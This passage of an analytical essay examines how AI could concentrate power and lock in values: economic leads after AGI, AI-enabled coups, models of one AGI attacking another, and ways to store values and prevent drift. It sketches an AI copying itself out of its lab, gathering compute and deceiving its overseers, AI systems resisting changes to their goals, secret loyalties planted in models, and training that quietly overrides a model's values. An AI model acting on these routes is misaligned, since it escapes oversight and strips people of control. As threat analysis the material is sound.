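The follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, and its output more than quadruples between the first row and the fourth. It has not made a mistake or slowed down, but a three-month lag now leaves it much further behind because the leader makes far more progress in that time.

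No economy can reach infinite output, so the value of a lead depends on how far along this curve a real economy could get. Factories take time to build, chips require energy and raw materials, and some experiments can't be sped up. Davidson estimates that just after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. On this curve, output doubles in a year when two years remain before *T*, and a three-month lead then gives the leader only 1.125 times its rival's output. But he finds it plausible that the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks, which would put the leader around the third or fourth row.

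Growth would also have to stop at some point. Once the leader has discovered nearly everything, it slows down and the follower catches up. The leader's advantage is therefore temporary unless it uses its lead to take something the follower cannot get later. Davidson's example is energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that seized most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead after losing its technological lead.

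The formula also leaves out copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies in which the leader's advantages in AI technology and in its use tend to shrink as the follower imitates it. The two advantages also reinforce each other, because using AI widely generates experience that improves the technology, and better technology is easier to use widely. If hardware is plentiful and AI progress isn't self-reinforcing, the lead grows when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinkage. Suppose each gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year without these feedbacks. The product of those rates is 0.04, so two feedbacks of 0.25, whose product is 0.0625, are enough to make the lead grow.

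Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up, and this share hardly depended on the length of the head start. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend on the assumptions Sytsma sampled, so they are not probabilities. He drew the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60 per cent of the runs should have had self-reinforcing AI progress from the start.

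Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing progress. Given the even sampling, this means that roughly four in five runs with such progress reached the gap, against about one in twenty without it. In this model, economic dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion but much more likely with one.

More conventional assumptions give much smaller effects. In another RAND model, which covers 2025 to 2045, AI agents could make an economy grow about 3.8 percentage points faster. If one country gained that much every year for 20 years and its rival gained nothing, the size of its economy relative to its rival's would roughly double. This would be a large shift in power but far less than world domination.

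Even a hundredfold economic lead would not automatically give its holder control. Sytsma says that economic dominance doesn't imply the ability to compel others by force. North Korea deters far richer countries with a small nuclear arsenal. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find its submarines, disable its missiles or intercept nearly everything it launched. A single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. A superintelligence might invent ways to do this, but high productivity alone would not be enough. Political control could be easier to gain, for instance by making other governments dependent on the leader's AI.

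The fourth premise is easy to overlook. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. An attempt would probably have failed, but many Americans would also have thought it monstrous, whereas an AI system might have no moral objection to taking control.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat an AI's decision whether to attack a rival as a gamble. The AI attacks if the expected value of attacking, based on its own estimate of its chance of success, is greater than the value of leaving the rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attack 0 and coexistence 60. It will attack if it estimates its chance of success at above 60 per cent. If profitable trade raises the value of coexistence to 95, it will attack only if its estimate is above 95 per cent. Designers could therefore make an attack less likely by giving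 AI systems goals that total control would do little to advance, if they can choose those goals reliably.

### Four routes, and whose values would rule

An AI system could act against its makers without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve when nobody can interfere. It might copy itself to computers outside the laboratory, acquire money and more computing power, and wait until it was confident of winning. It would have to deceive or overpower the people running it, and deal with any rival AI systems capable of stopping it. If it succeeded, the ruling values would be whatever values its training happened to give it.

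People could also use obedient AI to take power, a danger that Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems replaced these people, that check would disappear. A head of state could openly insist on military systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in a model that the government later adopts. Or a small group could keep for itself a system far better than anyone else's at hacking and strategy.

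In each of these cases the group's values would prevail, and those might be the values of one person. Successful alignment would help the plotters, but they would still risk a takeover by a misaligned AI, because they would have to give a great deal of power to systems that few other people could check.

A coup would normally deliver only one country. To dominate the others without a war, that country could try to outgrow them, and this is the possibility Davidson examines in most detail. He finds several obstacles:

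- **Trade.** The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large, and under accelerating growth the larger economy pulls ahead. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everybody else. Davidson thinks this is attainable, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (An eightfold increase in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already exceed half.
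- **Self-sufficiency.** No country can make advanced chips entirely by itself. If the leader suddenly stopped trading, output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. But the leader would keep its share of the total, and if economies were doubling every few weeks it would not take long to recover.
- **Copying.** American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories in other places. It might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Blocking sales like this would cost American companies a lot of money, and they would lobby against it.
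- **Precedent.** If 51 people out of 100 can exclude the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Members of a coalition might refuse to start for this reason, although a single country's government could prevent such a split.

Davidson's main doubt is whether the leading country could keep others from copying its technology. He tentatively concludes that it could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop that technology from spreading. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from a coalition of democracies that extends existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A group that had already seized power in a coup might try this too. In either case, the values of whoever governed the leading country or coalition would shape the world. Even if the leading countries were all still democracies, most of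 humanity would have no vote in them.

A company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, and nine months before its rivals catch up. Everyone else owns about $400 trillion. In nine months, the company's capital would grow to $512 trillion if it doubled every month, but only to about $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. Davidson originally doubted that it would double every month, but later added that this is more plausible if the company's AI has already improved well beyond AGI when the nine months begin.

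The last route is negotiation. Both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars, and Bostrom suggests that another catastrophe could build support for a stronger body. AI might also make agreements easier to enforce. William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a treaty under which two countries align all their military and police AI with the treaty's terms, and each verifies that the other has done so. Nobody can yet inspect an AI system well enough to know that it will uphold a treaty. If many countries signed a treaty that none of them could ever break, its enforcement system would have much of a singleton's power.

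A negotiated authority would follow a compromise between its founders' values, presumably weighted by their bargaining power. In the calculation above, the leader is 1.25 times as productive as the follower a year before *T*, and six times as productive 18 days before it, so the follower would probably get much better terms by negotiating at the earlier date. People with no representative at the talks, including those not yet born, would depend on the goodwill of those who were there.

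### The case for several powers

In a unipolar outcome, one dominant power shapes the future, while in a multipolar outcome, several powers shape it and none can overrule the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the task of estimating how likely a unipolar outcome is if at least one AGI exists that seeks power and plans strategically.

The basic model has two AGIs. The first starts preparing an attack as soon as it can, and the second starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same stage. Let *A* be the time needed for an attack, *D* the time needed for a defence, and *L* the second system's lag. The first system wins if *A* < *L* + *D*. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the attacker wins by one day. If limits on computing power make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the defence is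 ready after 126 (51 + 75), so both systems survive.

The time an AGI takes to become dangerous cancels out of the inequality because it is the same for both systems. This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which faster growth made a three-month lead much more valuable. Both results can hold if faster growth also shortens *A*, because a fixed lag then covers a larger share of the time an attacker needs.

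The model leaves out bargaining and attacks that fail by bad luck. It shows that a multipolar outcome depends on how long attacks and defences take and how long the lag lasts. If one expects attacks and defences to take days and the lag to last months, a single winner is very likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative figures for this case give a probability of at least 92 per cent. If attacks take about 30 days, defences take 3 and the lag is 15, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent, allowing for a few days' uncertainty in each number.

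Nobody knows which numbers are realistic. In cyber conflict, an attacker with the budget to find only one flaw will usually find one that the defender missed, so small budgets favour attack. With much larger budgets, defenders might find and fix nearly all the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally lean towards the view that conditions favour the attacker.

They would nonetheless prefer a multipolar outcome. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system takes over, there is a 10 per cent chance that it shares those values, but if many systems share power, about 10 per cent of them will be on humanity's side. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same.

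This argument assumes that the systems' values are independent. If all the developers use similar training methods, the same flaw might affect every system, leaving no friendly minority. Unfriendly systems could also cooperate with one another and ignore humans. If they acted as one, they would in effect be a single superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems might also fight long wars in which humans would be civilian casualties. They still tentatively judge several powers to be safer than one, and this seems reasonable as long as such wars are unlikely and alignment failures are not too closely correlated.

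Current evidence suggests that *L* is fairly short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January. If anyone can get an AI for free that matches the best from a few months earlier, it is hard to see how one company could keep a monopoly.

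The actual lag may be longer, however. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have described internal systems far more powerful than the public ones. Followers also learn from the products that leaders sell, so a company that planned to dominate the world could make its best model harder to copy by no longer selling access to it. Someone who downloads a model still needs the computing power to run it, so two groups with equally good AI might run very different numbers of copies.

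Ninety-three days is almost exactly the lead in the earlier calculation. A lead of that length makes very little difference at today's rates of economic growth, but it would amount to a factor of about six if output were doubling every nine days. The present gap is therefore reassuring only if growth does not speed up that much.

A laboratory could be far ahead in AI without its country getting far ahead in output, if most of the economy has to change how it works before it can benefit from AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain staff, satisfy insurers and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared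 AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes, in its list of what might follow the first AGI, a scenario headed "Not much", in which bottlenecks slow everything down, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope.

This is a good objection to the idea that a country would outgrow the world within months of building AGI. It has less force against a takeover by an AI system or a small group, because neither would need hospitals to change their procedures. Slow adoption might even help an attacker, since an electricity company could take a year to approve new security software, while a hacker needs no one's approval. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, this would lengthen *D* without affecting *A*, making a single winner more likely.

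## How values could be stored and followed without change

A ruler who controlled the whole world would still have successors, who tend to change things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove this obstacle. An institution would store a detailed specification of its values, build AI systems that follow it, and keep those systems from drifting. If this worked, the institution would pursue the same values until something outside it intervened.

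Finnveden and colleagues claim that this kind of stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They say that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could not later change. They assume only AI of roughly human level, because people understand that kind of intelligence better and the argument doesn't seem to need more. They are most confident about storing values, and less sure about building faithful AI and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of change.

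### Why a mind would preserve more than a text

Writing already preserves words very well. Americans can read the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" as it stood in 1791, but they disagree about whether it forbids decades of solitary confinement, and nobody can ask the people who drafted it. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about the Bible. Its writers still influence billions of people, but they did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about moral problems raised by new technologies.

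With AGI, an institution could store its founders' values in a system that answers questions about them. One option is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person did. Another is a new AI system that questions the founders at length about borderline cases and uses a huge record of their lives to predict what else they would have said. The founders might want all major decisions to be democratic, or a particular religion to receive due reverence, or the system to do whatever they would have wanted. If such instructions were only written down, later readers would have to decide most of what they meant.

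A system that predicts the founders' opinions might get them wrong, and nobody could check its predictions once the founders were dead. An emulation of a founder would avoid this problem, but it would preserve the founder's grudges and bad moods as well as the values.

### Copies and repairs

A digital mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, or bits, and a hardware fault can flip any of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, use the bit found in most of them.

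Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a bit, and each has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in each period, independently of the others. At the end of each period, a computer compares the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. The majority will be wrong only if at least three copies flip in the same period. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance that exactly three flip is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. Four or five flips are so unlikely that they hardly change the total. The majority is therefore wrong about once in 100,000 periods. With eleven copies, at least six have to flip in the same period, and the chance falls to about 4 in 10 billion.

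| Copies of the bit | Chance of a wrong majority in one period | Average wait for one, if a period is a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 days |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 280 years |
| 11 | 4 in 10 billion | 6 million years |
| 21 | 3 in 100 million billion | 85 trillion years |

If a mind had a trillion bits, eleven copies would still let through more than 400 errors a day, but 31 copies would keep every bit intact for about a billion years on average. Real hardware is also far more reliable than this example assumes, and error-correcting codes give the same protection in much less space than full copies.

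Without repairs, errors would accumulate, and after 100 periods each copy would have a 43 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority of the five copies would then have a 38 per cent chance of being wrong. With a repair after every period, the chance that the majority is ever wrong during those 100 periods is about 0.1 per cent.

Correcting errors by majority vote among copies also relies on the copies failing independently. Suppose that once in 10,000 periods, a bug in the repair program changes every copy in the same way. The chance of a wrong majority in any period is then at least 1 in 10,000, however many copies there are. Comparing the copies would not reveal the fault, because they would all match.

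Accidents such as earthquakes and meteorites can destroy every copy in one place, so the institution would spread its copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, and replace any it lost. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then wipe out the information. Spreading out the copies would not protect against a mistake in the original or a bug in software that every site uses.

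Errors can also occur while a mind is running, and an early error in a long computation could affect everything that follows. The institution could split the computation into parts, run each part several times on separate hardware, and pass the most common result on to the next part. Each extra repetition cuts the chance of error by a large factor, so the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, *w*. The total work is then proportional to *w* log *w*, compared with *w* for the unprotected computation. If *w* rises from a billion to a billion billion, log *w* doubles, so protecting each operation takes twice as much work. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem in the 1950s, and others have since found more efficient methods.

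Formation Research accepts this part of the argument and suggests countering lock-in by adding random errors to a ruling AI's parameters or designing the AI to restart at regular intervals. It admits that random errors would probably make the AI less capable in general, and that a sophisticated enough AI could redesign itself to remove the restarts. Restarts also seem a strange remedy, since they bring back the original values. They might give someone else a chance to seize power, but if nobody did, the restarts would make the lock-in more stable.

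### An easier version of alignment

Stored values have no effect unless something acts on them. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution would only have to solve a relatively easy version of the problem:

- **Human-level AI would be enough.** The institution would not have to control anything much more intelligent than its own staff.
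- **The AI would not have to be competitive.** A company that spent ten years studying how one system works would lose its customers to faster rivals. A dominant institution could ban the rivals' systems and take as long as it liked.
- **The values would not have to match exactly.** A ruler whose alternative is a long line of heirs with their own ideas might settle for an AI that shares most of the ruler's values. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could handle some borderline cases differently from its founders, provided that it stopped all the flagrant violations.

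Lock-in could also survive mistakes by the AI, as long as they were accidental. A firm can survive an accountant who sometimes adds up a column wrongly, but perhaps not one who is trying to ruin it.

An AI could be more dependable than human officials, who want status, sex and a long life as well as what their employer wants. Its designers could test copies of it in thousands of simulated crises, and might be able to read its thoughts. Emulated humans would be less suitable. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would care about its own happiness. Each would also want to be the leader, and would distrust rivals as Stalin did.

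An AI might protect its goals even without being told to. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes the worry that AI systems will resist changes to their goals because they can foresee that they would be less likely to pursue a goal after losing it. This resistance would help an institution that had specified its values correctly, but the AI would also resist attempts to correct any mistakes in them.

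This part of the argument is weakest on timing. An institution can ban competing AI and spend decades on testing only once it is dominant, and to become dominant it may have to rely on AI that it built in a hurry. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. They expect that misaligned AI systems, rather than humans, would then rule the world. They don't discuss whether those systems could keep their own values stable.

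### Preventing drift

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but an AI's goals can change even when its program runs without error. The AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might alter its goals unless they are stored in a separate file that learning doesn't modify.

The basic remedy is to go back to the original. Suppose each day of experience has a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanently changing an AI's values. Over a thousand years of continuous operation, the chance of such a change would be 97 per cent. If the institution restored the original every night, no change could last longer than a day. These resets serve the same purpose as the repairs in the storage example.

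But an AI whose memory was erased every day could never finish a long task such as designing a power station. For such tasks, Finnveden and colleagues propose letting some copies gain experience while copies that have spent much less time on the subject supervise them. The supervisors would have to approve each new design. They might not understand every detail, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic, and their own values would have had less opportunity to drift.

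Difficult questions of principle would go to fresh copies of the original. Suppose the institution's charter bans weapons of mass destruction, and somebody wants to build mining robots that reproduce. The institution starts up twenty copies. Some read about the minerals first, and others start with what might happen if the robots never stopped reproducing. A few copies advise on what the rest should read, and then all of them discuss the decision. If their verdicts depend on the order of their reading, something other than the charter is influencing them.

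MacAskill combines several of these measures in an example about a world power that wants to lock in a constitution. The world power builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It then either puts this AGI in charge of the government or makes every military and police AI obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases. These systems also stop anyone from building disloyal military or police AI. The world power stores copies of the AGI's parameters in several places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

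Each new version should be checked against the original, not just the previous version. If each version may differ from the one before by 1 per cent, every version will pass, but the hundredth could have little in common with the first. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping self-improving AI aligned, measures drift from the initial model for this reason. The judges can drift too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that developers who revise an AI judge using outputs it approved earlier may reinforce its blind spots.

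Finnveden and colleagues also suggest majority votes among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, but only to correct drift that is effectively random. The arithmetic is the same as for stored bits, and the voters' errors must likewise be independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies when voters' errors are correlated. It implies that *N* voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent voters. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and a million to about 5.

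Current models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of them, but it was often outvoted. Combining models from different developers helps only somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of AI-written software in which the gain in reliability was less than half of what would be expected if the models' errors were independent. It adds that a mixed group cannot make up for a fault in the specification they all work from.

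Copies of one AI would presumably have even more in common than those 15 models. This matters less for lock-in than for legal advice, because the institution wants its copies to be faithful to the original, and a prejudice they all inherited from it is not drift. The danger is that they might all change in the same way. If a new argument would convert any copy that heard it, a thousand copies that had heard it would vote unanimously.

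### How well current models keep their values

Developers already try to give AI models lasting values, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups tested how well these values survive further training. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, sets the model's stances early on, and that later training on people's preferences changes those stances very little.

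Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show that a value can be easy or very hard to remove, depending on the training method. They trained eleven versions of a Llama model whose answers to political survey questions ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then tried to make each version neutral. Further fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of opinions made all eleven neutral. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left the models close to where they had started when the mixture was even. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could make the most partisan versions neutral. Smaller models that learned from these models also acquired their preferences, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

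A few contrary examples can sometimes undo much of a model's training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. When the charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the last stage of training with 164 of its 8,192 examples changed to favour profit, and the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, this version could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as the first version. An institution that tested its AI's loyalty only by asking it questions could have missed the change.

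Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, put values and rewards into conflict. They trained an open OpenAI model to follow a constitution with five rules, one of them against helping anyone to cause serious harm, and then rewarded it for answering a certain kind of harmful request. Halfway through this training, it gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for the same model without the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about equal. Also rewarding the model for following the constitution on other prompts held its rate to 65 per cent. The model kept some of what it had learned, and it became hardly any more likely to lie.

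Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, but its score on separate alignment questions fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model without the reinforcement learning. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

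Introducing values earlier may also help. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that even harmless training on unrelated material eroded behaviour that developers had taught a model, but eroded it less if the model had earlier been trained on documents about its intended values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short moral reflections to about a tenth of a small model's training documents. Models trained on these reflections from the start came to rank truthfulness and justice above other values, but a model given them only towards the end of its initial training did not.

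In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' prompts and remained through repeated revisions, including one run of about a hundred. But the experiment measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the two differed in the experiment by Baines and colleagues.

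These results apply mainly to AI that keeps learning. A model's parameters do not change if nobody trains it further, and an institution would keep an unchanged copy for its resets. The institution would also control the training, whereas many of these researchers deliberately tried to dislodge the values. But it would have to let some copies learn new skills, and it might not notice if 2 per cent of the training material taught the wrong lesson. Supervising the copies could also get harder as they learn different things. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that models' language drifts when they learn unfamiliar tasks through reinforcement learning, and that models of the same type become less intelligible to one another when trained separately.

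All of these experiments were very short compared with a million years. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that there are mathematical results on how idealised agents could preserve their goals while modifying themselves. Whether language models would do so over many successive revisions is an open question.

### When the world no longer fits the values

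Goals refer to things in the world, and an AI may revise its ideas about what the world contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its goal may no longer be well defined. Suppose an AI knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The goal is still stored word for word, but the AI has to work out what the goal now refers to.

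De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching each state in the new model with the states in the old one that behave most like it. In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but not where it is in between. It then discovers there are five squares. The procedure matches the new ends with the old ends, and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

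Other goals are less straightforward. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same matching would send it to the fourth of the five. That makes sense if the goal was to be one step from the right-hand end, but if it was to be two steps from the left, the agent should stand in the middle. The original goal does not determine which was intended. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would require too much computation for a large model of the world.

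The same difficulty arises when the world changes. Suppose a charter guarantees one vote per person, and people later become able to copy their minds. A candidate makes a million copies of herself the night before an election. A perfect record of the charter doesn't settle how many votes she and her copies get, and if the founders never thought about copying, a perfect record of their minds might not settle it either. The institution could run the founders' recorded minds and ask them, but they would be forming a new opinion.

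The ghosts of Madison and Hamilton might also disagree about what the Constitution allows, and Madison's answer might depend on the year he was summoned from. In 1791 Hamilton wanted a national bank, and Madison argued that the Constitution did not allow Congress to create one. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one.

Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that the original values always have a definite implication, but they suggest signs that an AI has drifted rather than just responded to new information. Its conclusion might plainly contradict the original values, or depend on something it agrees is irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. A less-informed copy of the AI, given a fair summary of its reasoning, might also conclude that the AI had broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. For cases that remain unclear, they favour a central interpreter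 whose rulings every other AI follows. This would keep different parts of the institution from developing different values, but it would not guarantee that the founders would have agreed with the rulings. Over a million years, a long series of reasonable rulings could take the institution far from the founders' values.

### Reflection and stagnation

The methods so far assume that different institutions could keep different values. But if there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful being would discover, an institution founded on conquest and one founded on kindness might eventually agree. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously and say that, if it is true, their claim that many different value systems could be made stable is false for institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously and holds only for those that refuse to pursue some questions.

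The six models in Stroganov's experiment probably shared values more because their developers all train them to be helpful assistants than because AIs converge on moral truths. It also isn't obvious why an AI with the goal of enforcing a constitution would give up that goal after discovering a moral truth, since it might understand the truth without being motivated to act on it.

Even if reflection would lead everyone to the same values, people and institutions could avoid reflecting, and values that would not survive reflection could then last indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own minds precisely, and that a religious zealot might choose to become so certain of a doctrine that no evidence could change their mind. Similarly, if some argument reliably made an institution's AI systems question their principles, the institution could use weaker AI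 to recognise that argument and keep the other systems from encountering it. If choosing the best option required understanding the argument, the institution could choose a worse option that was certainly not disastrous. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy.

New inventions would still create cases that the founders had not considered, such as the candidate with a million copies. An institution with enough power over everyone else could also avoid these cases by halting technological progress and most other social change. Its AI systems would then have little left to learn, and so little to make them drift. This option is one reason Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth.

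Preventing change in this way would do great harm. Incurable diseases would remain incurable, and any injustice the founders had overlooked would continue, because the institution would suppress the arguments against it. If it stopped technological progress before people could live elsewhere in space, it would also end when complex life on Earth dies out, probably within one to two billion years, as the Sun changes.

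## How a dominant power could remain in place

An institution that preserves its values can still lose power, for example in a war. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues call an institution dominant if it has uncontested military and economic power, can produce as many reliably loyal AI systems as it needs, and tries to stay in charge for as long as possible. No such institution has ever existed, so they examine why ordinary states have fallen and which of those causes would still apply to a dominant one.

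### What ended past regimes

Foreigners ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew it. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan suppressed guns almost completely while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

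A world government, with no foreigners to fight or envy, would escape a dilemma that Caplan describes in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*. Totalitarian states need reliable successors, but as long as free countries exist, they must either expose those successors to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind. A global regime could keep its heirs ignorant and let its economy stagnate, because nobody would overtake it.

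Tim Worstall, commenting on a Caplan post at Econlib (2005), cited ancient Egypt as an example of a totalitarian state that lasted for thousands of years without outside pressure. No single regime lasted nearly that long, since Egypt had about thirty dynasties and several long periods of division in that time. More relevant to value lock-in, much of its religion and its idea of kingship did last that long.

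New technology has also changed what societies value. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over the more equal habits of foragers, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important, but Finnveden and colleagues think they might stop mattering much earlier. A technology that suits one group's values can decide which of two equally strong groups wins, but a small advantage makes no difference to the opponents of a coalition that already controls nearly everything. This argument works better for farming than for printing, because the press also converted some of the people in power. An institution run by AI would have to guard against ideas that could convert its AI systems, which is the problem of drift again.

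Finally, many regimes have fallen to their own people. Usually the army or the police either led the revolt or declined to stop it. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Ceaușescu was dead within days. Loyal AI soldiers would not change sides, so a revolt could succeed only by defeating them. That would be close to impossible if the regime were much stronger than its population.

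The list omits some causes, such as the debts that helped ruin the French monarchy. But Finnveden and colleagues claim only that past instability is weak evidence against future stability. That claim seems right, because most of the usual causes of instability depend on rivals, mortality or human helpers.

### Ageless dictators and designed successors

Caplan considers mortality the most important factor. In a post at Econlib (2010), he blames the fall of the Soviet Union on a generation of "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev", who were not ruthless enough to keep power. He writes that Stalin would have murdered a few million people in the same situation and would still be ruling. Wiblin and Harris (2018) say in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* that Caplan gives an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still have been in charge in 2018 if he had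 not aged.

Their guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagrees. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the risk of losing power, then modelled a world without ageing. Authoritarian rulers stay in office for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would stay only about four years longer. New dictators have many enemies and often fall quickly. Those who survive get rid of their rivals, so the risk drops, then slowly climbs again, partly because of age. Relatively few die at home in bed, and most are removed by the powerful people around them.

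The two views imply very different risks of a reign ending. An average reign of 16 years implies a risk of about 6 per cent a year, if the risk is constant. An ageless dictator facing that risk from 1953, when Stalin died, would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of still ruling in 2018. Caplan's figure requires a risk of about a third of 1 per cent a year.

Stalin, however, was an unusual dictator, who by 1953 had ruled for about a quarter of a century and killed most of his potential rivals. An average is also a poor guide to extreme cases. If 49 dictators in 50 gained nothing and the fiftieth gained 200 years, the average would rise by four years, but only the fiftieth would matter for lock-in.

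Sandberg's data also come from a world where every dictator needs human generals. If he is right about how dictators fall, replacing the generals with loyal AI would prolong their rule much more than any medicine could. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medical advances or better methods of holding on to power may explain this.

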